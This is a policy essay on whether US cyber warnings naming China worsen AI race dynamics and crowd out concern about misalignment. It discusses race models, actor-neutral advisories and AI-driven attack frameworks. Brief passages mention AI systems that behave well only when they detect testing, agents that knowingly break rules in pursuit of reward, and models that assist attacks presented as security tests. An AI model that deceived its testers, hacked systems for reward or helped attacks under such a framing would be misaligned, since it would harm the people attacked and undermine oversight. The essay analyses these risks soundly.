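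AI makes it even harder to tell defense from offense, because the same chips and models have civilian and military uses. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the difficulty also depends on how closely a country's companies are tied to its government and army. For years the United States allowed sales to Chinese civilian customers but refused exports that would directly help the Chinese military. As American officials came to doubt that they could tell the two apart, they restricted exports to the whole country, most notably of advanced chips in October 2022. They said they were only trying to limit China's military. A semiconductor expert told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

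Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that WIRED traced the key work on the controls to a small group that included Buchanan, who later became a White House technology adviser. He may well have thought the controls were worth the alarm they would cause. Still, understanding the dilemma evidently isn't enough for a government to escape it.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how alarm can pass back and forth between China and the United States. The success of ChatGPT made Chinese leaders fear that they were falling behind and that the technology might threaten their rule. They responded by regulating generative AI and promoting China's own. When the Chinese company DeepSeek then released an impressive model, Americans worried in turn. The Chinese response suggests that fear of a rival does not always lead to less control, since China's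 leaders added rules while trying to catch up. However, they wanted those rules to protect domestic stability, and a model can avoid every forbidden political topic and still be misaligned.

The charge against CISA is only that its warnings add to existing fears. The United States and China would probably be competing over AI even if Volt Typhoon had never existed.

### What enmity does to safety

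The complaint about AI also assumes that fear of a rival makes people careless with their own technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this effect. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

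A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care which team wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team can either win with safety s or stand aside and let a rival win with safety r. Winning is worth s on average and standing aside is worth (1 − e)r, so the team prefers to win when

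s > (1 − e)r.

This rule follows from the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though they don't print it. If the rival is fairly careful (r = 0.9) and the team dislikes it only a little (e = 0.2), the team prefers to win only if its own safety is above 0.72. At e = 0.8 the threshold drops to 0.18, so the team would accept almost an 82 percent chance of disaster rather than let a careful rival win.

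Nobody can measure e for a real country, and a high value isn't necessarily a mistake. If an authoritarian government would use powerful AI to dominate everyone else, other countries should be very reluctant to let it win. So we can't use the model to tell whether Americans are too afraid of China. But it does help explain why critics care so much about anything that increases Americans' fear, since a team with high enmity will take risks it would otherwise find absurd.

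The same model gives defenders of the China-threat framing a good reply. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by ∆. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to more than ∆ below the leader's level, s, so its chance of winning safely would be at most s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when s is at most ∆/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of ∆/e, or complete safety if ∆ is larger than e.

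A bigger lead lets the leading developer be more cautious, and preventing theft preserves that lead. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If better security doubles the lead to 0.4, safety rises to 1, meaning the leader can take every precaution and still win. On this view, an agency that persuades AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies reduces the pressure to hurry.

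This seems right but incomplete, because safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. If the campaign needed to get companies to improve their security were so alarming that it also doubled enmity, to 0.8, the leader's safety would be back at 0.5. It also matters whose enmity rises. The model gives both teams the same e, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, the enmity that matters is Beijing's fear of an American victory. A warning that frightens a utility manager in Ohio then does little harm by itself, but it does more if Chinese leaders take it as a sign that Washington intends to use AI against them.

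The reply also works only for leads over China. An American company that keeps its models from Chinese spies gains no lead time over its American competitors, which may be the rivals it worries about most.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They modeled two teams with maximum enmity, in a case where the most a team can gain from skill equals the most it can gain by dropping all precautions. Their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and 67 percent if both know everything. Halving the enmity lowers the second figure to about 42 percent. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than a team that can only guess. Public warnings that Chinese companies are copying American models might therefore do some harm simply because American companies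 learn from them that their lead is short.

Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, although the point above may sound like a reason for it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a newer model of a related problem. AI companies often have more capable systems internally than they have released, and their rivals can respond only to what they can see. The longer a company's progress stays hidden, the more it can gain by secretly breaking an agreement to go slowly. Security measures that hide a company's progress as well as its models could lengthen this delay. A company can avoid this by guarding its models closely while letting outsiders verify how capable they are, though that takes more trust than keeping everyone out.

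### Caution and competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky divides concerns about advanced AI into two frames. Karnofsky co-founded the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. People in the "competition" frame mainly worry about who will get powerful AI first, and tend to favor speeding up their own side. People in the "caution" frame mainly worry that someone will build it too quickly and lose control of it, so they favor slowing down and improving relations between the major powers. Each group often thinks the other's policies are harmful.

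Karnofsky fears that the competition frame will win by default, for poor reasons. People find it more exciting to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to prevent an impersonal accident, and they are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up AI is also lucrative, while misalignment sounds like science fiction. It is much easier to picture the threat from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese officer with the password to a water plant, than a program that behaves well in every test because it can tell that it is being tested.

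But Karnofsky takes both frames seriously. He accepts that a cautious person might even want one country to hurry now, to gain enough of a lead to slow down later. Which frame fits better depends largely on how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If it is easy, the first country to build powerful AI will probably be able to use it as it likes, so it makes sense to focus on which country that is. If it is very hard, it hardly matters who is first. He cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that AI systems not doing what their developers intend would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.

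Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, attacks the competition frame more directly, calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, lays out much of the evidence. China's main plan for AI focuses on spreading it through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. Nor has the Chinese government tried to gather the country's computing power into one national effort, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, along with the claim that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is a bit more guarded,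 saying that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also think people keep repeating the story because it is useful. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models ran a website claiming the bill would let China take the lead.

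"Fiction" is too strong a word for the race if it means that China isn't competing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urging officials to master advanced chips. China's current five-year plan also mentions exploring ways to develop AGI, as Transformer acknowledges. However, Xi warned in the same session of "unprecedented risks and challenges", which suggests that winning isn't his only concern. A mistaken belief in a race can also create one, as a group of British writers argues in essays covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

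Officials can treat AI as a security matter without treating China as the threat, because they can choose which part of the technology to worry about. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, they could have taken it as a warning about any company, in any country, that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download and modify. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, instead said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. CISA has a similar choice when it titles an advisory, because it can name either the country or the technique.

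In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China has already weakened what "safety" means in AI. Engineers traditionally ask how much risk society will accept, then demand evidence that a system stays below that level. In their view, AI companies have kept terms from this process, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", but dropped much of the substance, and use the arms race as an excuse. Khlaaf and Myers West worry particularly about military uses, where an unreliable model could kill people and give an adversary a weakness to exploit.

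Khlaaf and Myers West are uncomfortable allies for people who worry about misalignment, because they call existential risk from AI speculative and blame AI safety organizations as well as companies for letting technologists decide how much risk everyone else should bear. The history they recount also complicates the argument. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped invent modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people already accepted risks of that size in daily life. So a country can be in an arms race and still set demanding limits. Khlaaf and Myers West would say this is their point, since the rivalry with China is no excuse for doing less.

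### How displacement is supposed to work

These critics believe that attention to one danger reduces the attention, money or authority given to another, but they rarely explain how. There seem to be four ways this could happen, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The simplest argument that naming an adversary hides misalignment is about attention. Officials have limited hours for reading and meetings, and a vivid enemy takes up more of them than an abstract accident. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI governance in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". But attention to one danger can also increase attention to another. Under Biden, some officials worried about China largely because they thought AGI might arrive soon, and some of the think tanks that influenced them had a funder concerned about global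 catastrophes. A security official who starts by reading about stolen models may go on to read about misaligned ones. Psychologists and political scientists can test the attention argument by showing people warnings about China and measuring whether their concern about misalignment falls.

Fear of China could displace money for AI safety even if it doesn't displace attention. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after years of warnings about China from technology companies and defense officials. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of an arms race wins American AI companies the patronage of their government. This shows that fear of China brings in money, but displacement also requires taking money from something else. Moving ten CISA analysts from testing AI models to looking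 for Chinese hackers would displace testing, but it would not be displaced if Congress funded ten additional analysts and left the testing budget alone.

Focusing on China could also displace attention from misalignment through threat models, which are security teams' descriptions of who might attack them, why and how. A threat model written with China in mind assumes a human enemy outside the organization who is probably after secrets or a way to cause damage. It also assumes that the enemy's government might respond to sanctions or threats. A misaligned AI agent may already have permission to be on the network, and it has no government and would not be deterred by sanctions. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

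This route seems especially plausible to methodical security people, because a team can care a great deal about misalignment and still use a checklist that has no place for it. This route is also the easiest to fix, because the team can classify attackers by what they can do, much as RAND did.

Reluctance to slow down would be the most serious form of displacement. A company that finds signs of misalignment may have to stop training a model or delay its release. That decision is expensive in any case, and it is much harder to make if executives believe China will use the time to get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". People who understand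 misalignment can still reason this way, because they may think that losing to China would be worse.

In its strict form, their reasoning is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, though each would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They think that racing makes the other side more likely to race, that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that sacrifices safety for speed may harm itself as well as its rival. Rendall and colleagues add that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, which would leave the winner with the risks and few of the benefits.

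American rhetoric can also make caution harder to defend in China. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan began by announcing a race for global dominance. At an AI conference in Shanghai shortly afterward, one Chinese participant said that the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer.

Company decisions would be better evidence than a conference remark or senators' slogans, which establish little. The critics would have a clear case if a company found that its model was deceiving its testers and released it on schedule because of China. If the company instead delayed the release despite complaining loudly about China, the rhetoric would matter less than the critics think.

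## The case for warning about behavior rather than countries

So far both sides have mostly argued about warnings that name China. CISA could also write actor-neutral warnings, which describe techniques and weaknesses regardless of who the attacker is. It would leave attribution, meaning a public statement of who carried out an intrusion, to the FBI, the White House or private security companies. For example, CISA might tell water utilities that intruders are getting in through old routers and copying password files, and explain how to detect them, without saying who they are.

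The position depends on most defensive advice being the same whoever attacks. The advice on keeping Salt Typhoon out largely fit that description, and CISA's web page *Nation-State Cyber Actors* suggests that other advice does too. The page covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and according to it, the four governments have somewhat different aims. North Korea, for instance, hacks partly to raise money. But the page gives a single list of steps against all of them, such as fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit, correcting common configuration mistakes, keeping good logs and limiting what administrators' accounts can do.

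### Reasons to leave the country out

Warnings about behavior tend to stay useful longer than warnings about countries. One of the better arguments for this is in *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices*, an advisory CISA published in April 2026 with the UK's NCSC and agencies from eight other countries. It explains how hackers linked to China hide by sending their traffic through networks of hijacked home routers, cameras and other devices. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

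These networks make it hard to recognize an attacker by address. New devices join as owners update or throw away old ones, several hacking groups may share a network, and some networks also carry the ordinary browsing of legitimate customers. The agencies therefore expected fixed lists of bad addresses to become less effective. They described the structure that most of the networks share, a chain of hijacked devices much like Volt Typhoon's Silent Train, because a description of every known network would have been out of date immediately.

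Most of the resulting advice would work against anyone who used such a network, including a criminal gang. The advice is for organizations to learn which of their devices can be reached from the internet and what normal connections to them look like. If a utility's engineers always log in from the office, a login from someone's home broadband is worth investigating even if the address isn't on any list of known malicious addresses. The main exception is a suggestion that the largest organizations track each Chinese network as if it were a separate hacking group.

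An actor-neutral warning can also go out sooner, because investigators don't have to establish who is responsible first. In February 2026 CISA and its partners warned that hackers were breaking into Cisco SD-WAN systems, which manage the links between an organization's sites, through a previously undisclosed flaw. The summary of the warning on the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* page mentions only "malicious cyber actors". Administrators could act on the warning at once, whereas a month's delay to identify the country responsible would have given the hackers another month to use the flaw.

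A warning about behavior also reaches people who don't expect a foreign government to take an interest in them. A small clinic might reasonably ignore a warning about the Chinese military, even though it needs the same backups and updates to survive a ransomware attack. Some of the advice also helps with accidents. If an employee stops a pump by typing the wrong command, the utility needs working manual controls just as much as it would after a hack. It would also need them if a misbehaving AI agent sent the command.

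Finally, a warning that names no country gives a rival government less to respond to. Beijing can deny that it hacked a telephone company, demand the evidence, or accuse the United States of doing the same, but it would find it harder to object to a warning that many routers still have their factory passwords. Such a warning would also give less support to a senator who wants to retaliate. This advantage shrinks if the FBI or Microsoft names China in the same week.

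### What the warning loses

A warning that doesn't name a culprit may be dull, and so less likely to persuade executives to spend money. But describing a victim might work as well as naming an enemy. A utility manager could find a similar town losing its water for three days more alarming than anything about Chinese strategy. The victim would have to be willing to be described, though, and Volt Typhoon hasn't yet caused an outage.

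More seriously, a warning that omits the country may hide what the intruder wants. Suppose a utility discovers that someone has stolen an administrator's password. A ransomware gang would probably demand payment fairly soon, whereas Volt Typhoon might do nothing for years and then cut off the water during a war. CISA could say, without naming a country, that the intruders seem to be keeping their access so they can disrupt services later. But a sensible manager would ask when, and CISA couldn't give a useful answer without mentioning China and Taiwan.

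Silence about the culprit can also look evasive. If Microsoft has already blamed China and CISA refers only to malicious actors, people may suspect that the agency is under political pressure or knows less than it should. CISA's refusal to release its 2022 report on weak telephone networks makes such suspicions more plausible. Silence would also leave the public relying more on security companies, each of which sees only part of the internet and has products to sell.

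These objections mostly count against hiding the attribution, but they don't show that it belongs in the title. CISA could write a warning about hijacked routers, say in the third paragraph that the FBI attributes the campaign to China, and explain why that matters for ports and power companies. Readers would lose very little, and the advice would still make sense to someone worried about criminals.

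### How often CISA names China

Critics of China-threat framing often write as if CISA mainly warned about China. One way to check is to count CISA's advisories, which are in-depth reports that often cover attackers' methods and the traces they leave. CISA distinguishes these from alerts, which are short summaries.

The count below includes each new cybersecurity advisory once, classified by the country named in its title. It excludes alerts, fact sheets, general guidance and updates to older advisories. An advisory that discusses a country only in its text counts as naming no state. One about "pro-Russia hacktivists" counts as Russia, even though hacktivists are not necessarily state employees.

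| Period | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea | No state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to early April 2024 (incomplete) | 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least 4 |
| April 2024 to August 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 (incomplete) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The middle row is the most reliable. It comes from a copy of CISA's advisory feed kept by CERT@VDE (2025), a German security response team for industrial companies. The 13 advisories from late August 2024 to June 2025 also appear in CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories*. Of the 21 advisories, 14 name no state and about a tenth name China. Eight concern ransomware, including one that also names Iran, while seven name any of the four governments. CISA seems to have published at least three of the 21 without partners, none of which names a state. If we count only joint advisories, 11 of the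 remaining 18 still name no state.

The other rows are much weaker. For the first of them, CISA's *China State-Sponsored Cyber Threat* lists the joint advisories on China, two in 2023 and one in February 2024, but there is no equally complete list of the other advisories. The four that name no state cover three ransomware groups and a set of common configuration mistakes. They come from partial listings in Podchaser, a podcast directory, and in CYNET CSIRT's *NSA and CISA Red and Blue Teams Share Top Ten Cybersecurity Misconfigurations*. China's share of the total for this period could therefore be large or small.

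Most of the last row comes from lists kept by the security company AttackIQ, the water utilities' threat-sharing group WaterISAC, and the Pentagon's cyber crime center, DC3. It also includes the covert-networks advisory and another from April 2026, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which CISA co-wrote. The row stops before two publications that US agencies issued about Chinese companies in autumn 2026, one naming Integrity Technology Group and one on distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). If both counted, China's total since April 2024 would be five, the same as Russia's.

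The rule excludes the March 2024 fact sheet on Volt Typhoon and the December 2024 guidance for telephone companies, two of CISA's more important publications about China. It also excludes May 2024 guidance for charities, journalists and activists that warned about all four governments, according to The Record's *Civil society under increasing threats from ‘malicious’ state cyber actors, US warns*. Including all three would raise China's share, but it would probably still be well below half.

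CISA also does a lot of work that rarely involves naming a country. Its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities lists software flaws that attackers are already using. When CISA added a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server in June 2026, the notice reproduced in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* attributed such attacks only to "malicious cyber actors". The directive that created the catalog is binding on federal civilian agencies and covers flaws that carry significant risk to the federal government, whoever exploits them.

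Secure by Design, CISA's campaign to persuade manufacturers to build safer products, starts from the same idea. A router that won't run until its factory password is changed is safer against attackers from any country. But the campaign's January 2024 alert to makers of small-office routers did single out the China-linked group Volt Typhoon.

By volume, the claim that CISA's messaging centers on China is wrong, at least for the period with good data. The claim is more plausible when judged by which warnings people notice. In January 2024 the heads of four agencies testified at a hearing devoted to China. No ransomware gang in the table has had a hearing like that. CISA's *People's Republic of China Threat Overview and Advisories* begins with Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon and lists five initiatives against Chinese hackers. CISA's *Russia Cyber Threat Overview and Advisories* is much shorter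 and consists mainly of advice to fix known flaws.

Outside commentators sometimes bring the subject back to China even when CISA has warned about someone else. *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses CISA's warning about Iranian hackers and then says the threat goes "far beyond Iran", giving Salt Typhoon as its first example. CISA's leaders do not always focus on China in their own speeches. In September 2026, for instance, Andersen spoke only of adversaries.

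These examples aren't a systematic count of speeches and articles, but they suggest that China is much more prominent than its share of advisories. Some of that prominence is deserved, because officials should give more weight to a military preparing to disable ports than to a ransomware gang, and a count of advisories treats them equally. But prominence matters more to the argument about race dynamics than the number of advisories does, because a hundred notices about software flaws that only administrators read are unlikely to influence Congress or Beijing.

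### Warnings that do both

Many warnings use neutral language in some places and name a country in others. In the August 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon, the agencies dropped the group's nickname but kept its country. CISA explained that it called the hackers simply "APT actors" "to focus on the behavior, not the alias", but the advisory's title blames "Chinese State-Sponsored Actors".

The agencies had a good practical reason to drop the nickname. Security companies name groups independently, and nobody has the authority to settle which name is right. The activity overlapped with groups that different companies call Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA, RedMike, UNC5807 and GhostEmperor. If the advisory had been about "Salt Typhoon", an administrator whose security supplier uses the name RedMike might not have realized it applied to her. The overlap was also only partial, so using one company's name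 could have misled people about which intrusions the agencies meant.

The warning is still about China. In the press release, CISA listed the nicknames again, and both officials it quoted, Gottumukkala and the FBI's Leatherman, referred to PRC-sponsored hackers. Under a policy of focusing on behavior, the agencies would have changed the title first. They could have called the advisory something like "Countering Long-Term Compromise of Telecommunications Routers" and named China in the summary. Their choice helps the people who search for intruders, but it would do little to reassure a critic of China-threat framing.

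The February 2024 guide to living-off-the-land techniques is closer to the actor-neutral position because it applies to any intruder. CISA and its partners found that many organizations lacked the basic practices to detect these techniques, so attackers could keep using them with almost no investment in their own tools. The guide describes weaknesses that make it hard for administrators to tell an intruder's activity from a colleague's.

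Pairing the guide with the main advisory on Volt Typhoon seems sensible, since the advisory explained who was behind the activity and why, while the guide explained how to catch anyone who did the same. The news about China probably also brought the guide more readers. For example, NASCUS's *CISA and Partners Release Advisory on PRC-sponsored Activity & Supplemental Guidance* passed on both documents together. NASCUS represents state regulators of credit unions, and credit unions presumably worry more about theft than about a war over Taiwan.

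A drawback of the pairing is that CISA lists the guide among its publications on Chinese hackers, where someone dealing with a ransomware gang might never look. If the agency wants people to use general advice against all attackers, it should probably also list that advice under the technique it addresses.

The clearest actor-neutral warning is the alert of 30 November 2026 on agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that use AI models to carry out several stages of a cyberattack with little human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* gives Microsoft's description of how one of them, ARTEX, works. A person chooses the target, and an AI model divides the job into goals. Other AI agents then plan and carry out the attack, and another reports the results.

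CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure companies. It named five of the tools, but neither MeriTalk nor Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* reports that it named any country. The alert's main point is that the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets at once, but don't change the methods they use or the flaws they exploit. CISA therefore repeated familiar advice about updates, stronger login checks and dividing up networks. It also added advice for dealing with fast attackers, such as watching for sudden bursts of activity and deciding in advance who is authorized to contain an attack.

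This shows that a warning can be specific without naming an attacker. Volt Typhoon's intruders are quiet, so defenders should look for small oddities in how people use their accounts. The new tools are noisy, and Ireland's cyber agency suggests planting decoys, because a fast automated attacker will probably touch them. The same group can also use both approaches. Microsoft reported on 25 November that Salt Typhoon, known for hiding in routers for long periods, was among the Chinese groups using ARTEX. A company that knew only that Salt Typhoon might attack it wouldn't know whether to look for a quiet intrusion or a noisy one.

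AI tools may also make it less useful to ask who would want to attack a particular organization. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that skilled human attackers were scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets, whereas AI agents are cheap enough to use for searching an obscure company's forgotten websites and old software. If he is right, many organizations will have to defend themselves against attackers with no particular interest in them, and a warning about a country will be less useful to them than it used to be.

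Attribution came from outside CISA, as the actor-neutral position recommends. Microsoft named two North Korean groups as well as the Chinese ones. The FBI had warned on 13 November that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" were using ARTEX, and that some of them went from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in under three hours. So the public could learn about China's part, and CISA's advice was still useful to a bank robbed by criminals using the same software.

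The FBI did mention China when it described the AI models that attackers used. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the bureau examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found that they mostly ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. It attributed this to the models' abilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards when someone presents an attack as a security test. Anyone can use a cheap Chinese model, so the finding is useful for understanding the models but doesn't show where the attackers are from, a difference that a hurried reader could easily miss.

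CISA's alert also fits awkwardly with its own strategy. Five weeks earlier, the agency had promised to give less priority to approaches that don't depend on who the threat is. It still took such an approach when it had to explain a new kind of attack that criminals and several governments were using at once, probably because any other would have left out some of the attackers.

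## Did the warnings harden the rivalry?

American cyber policy has become more aggressive since CISA began warning about Volt Typhoon in 2023, but the timing alone does not show that the warnings helped cause the change. Chinese hackers had been inside some American networks for years before the first warning, and their break-ins could have led to both the warnings and the more aggressive policy.

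One way to judge whether CISA's warnings hardened the rivalry is to check, for each later decision, whether the people who made it cited the warnings and whether they would probably have done the same without them. Comparing two identical countries that had suffered identical break-ins, only one of which told the public, would be better but isn't possible. The available test is crude because a politician can cite an advisory to support something she had already decided to do, and a warning can influence a president who never mentions it.

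If CISA had left China out of its advisories, newspapers would still have reported that China had broken into American infrastructure. Microsoft published its own account of Volt Typhoon in May 2023, and the FBI and the White House have often spoken about Chinese hackers. The effect of CISA naming China was therefore probably a good deal smaller than the effect of the whole story.

The United States introduced its controls on chip exports, probably its most important measure in the AI rivalry, in October 2022. That was seven months before the first Volt Typhoon advisory, so the warnings about Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon could not have prompted the controls. CISA had already published some warnings about Chinese hackers, but they had attracted much less attention.

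### The American turn to offense

Mike Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, called for retaliation in a CBS News interview in December 2024. He said Washington had focused on its own defenses for too long and needed to start "going on the offense", according to Republic World's *US needs to do more make cyber attackers pay, Trump adviser says* (2024). He wanted to impose harsher consequences on the governments and private hackers who steal American data, and he thought technology companies could help. He didn't say what the new administration would do about Salt Typhoon.

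Waltz was reacting to what the hackers had done, and he hardly needed CISA to tell him about it. They had reportedly got into Trump's and Vance's phones, and a president-elect would presumably hear about that however CISA worded its advisories. Waltz's remark about "time bombs" in water systems and ports owes more to the agency. In May 2023, Microsoft had suggested with only moderate confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. CISA and its partners were much more confident in February 2024. Anyone who wanted to retaliate against China then had a better argument, which carried the authority of several governments.

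In July 2025 Congress passed a large budget law that included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations. CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defense spending, discussed this money alongside military exercises, equipment stockpiles and a missile defense system for Guam. It took the law as a sign that lawmakers thought the Indo-Pacific needed much more investment. The annual defense bill that followed gave Cyber Command about $73 million for cyberspace operations and $314 million for its headquarters, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*.

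Volt Typhoon may have made these sums easier to approve. But Congress was preparing for a possible war with China well before 2023, and a military that expects such a war will want to be able to hack the other side. Lawmakers would probably have funded hacking along with the exercises and missile defenses even if CISA had written only about "malicious cyber actors".

The fullest statement of the new policy is the White House's seven-page *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026). In it, the White House promised to use "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" and to defeat adversaries before they get into American networks. It also said it would not limit its responses to cyberspace and would give private companies incentives to find and disrupt adversaries' networks.

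The strategy never mentions China, CISA, Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon. The White House illustrated its resolve with operations against online scammers, Iran's nuclear program and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The passage on adversaries who sell cheap AI with built-in censorship is probably mainly about China, and the one on protecting power grids and water utilities would fit Volt Typhoon well. Still, a government that wanted to use CISA's warnings to justify an offensive policy could easily have cited them here. The White House may have left China out for diplomatic reasons, since Trump was planning to visit Beijing that spring, so the omission is only moderate evidence that the warnings didn't matter.

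The age of the ideas is better evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six parts resembled earlier government policy. The part on shaping adversaries' behavior, which contains most of the language about offensive operations, resembled a 2020 proposal from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up. In 2018, Cyber Command had adopted a doctrine of confronting hackers on foreign networks. The United States would therefore probably have had some version of this policy even if Volt Typhoon had never come to light.

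The Congressional Research Service thought the new strategy's tone was more aggressive, and it saw a real change in the role of companies. The previous administration wanted companies to share information and build safer products. The new strategy suggested that they would take on hackers directly, months before Trump said they could join offensive strikes. The Service had asked in March who would approve the targets, what weapons companies could use, and who would be liable for mistakes.

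A company that hit back at Volt Typhoon by attacking the address it could see at the end of a Silent Train chain might disable an American family's router. If it traced the chain to the rented server abroad and attacked that instead, it might cut off the server owner's other customers. If such a strike took down computers in China, Chinese officials would have little reason to care whether a company or Cyber Command was responsible.

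CISA's warnings probably made offensive policies easier to defend without being the reason for them. The most direct contribution was Easterly's call in early 2025 to hold Chinese infrastructure at risk, but she was about to leave office and the incoming officials already agreed with her.

### What voters want

The warnings could also harden policy more indirectly, by making voters angry enough to demand retaliation. Political scientists have tested part of this idea in experiments, describing attacks to members of the public and asking them what the government should do.

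In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) compared Americans' reactions to attacks carried out by different means. People were less willing to support retaliating with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it was about as serious as the other attacks. This suggests that a cyberattack on a power plant would create less pressure for airstrikes than a bomb that did the same damage.

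In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel television news reports of terrorist attacks on infrastructure. The attacks were either cyber or conventional, and some were deadly. Among the cyberattacks, only the deadly ones produced strong support for retaliation. Anger explained this effect better than anxiety or a sense of threat did.

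This is mildly reassuring about CISA's warnings. Volt Typhoon has killed nobody and, as far as the public knows, has never switched anything off. If people respond to it as they did in these experiments, the news that it had a password to a water plant should produce little demand for retaliation. The finding about anger also suggests that fear and the desire for revenge are somewhat different, so a utility manager can be worried enough to buy a firewall without wanting to attack anyone.

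But officials have often described attacks that haven't happened, as Easterly and Gallagher did at the 2024 hearing. A listener who pictures people dying in such an attack might react more like someone who has seen a report of a deadly one. Neither experiment tested this, because both used descriptions of attacks that had already taken place.

They also can't show what effect naming a country in a technical warning has. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same article about hijacked routers at water utilities, with one version calling the intruders the Chinese military and the other calling them "hackers." They could then ask people to divide $100 million between Cyber Command and the utilities. Even that would measure only what people say shortly after reading the article. Few voters have opened a CISA advisory, and the people who write cyber strategies have access to classified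 briefings. An experiment on congressional staff would be more useful, though much harder to arrange.

### The defenders' budget

CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025 even though it had warned about China, which suggests that fear of China did not mainly benefit those who raised the alarm.

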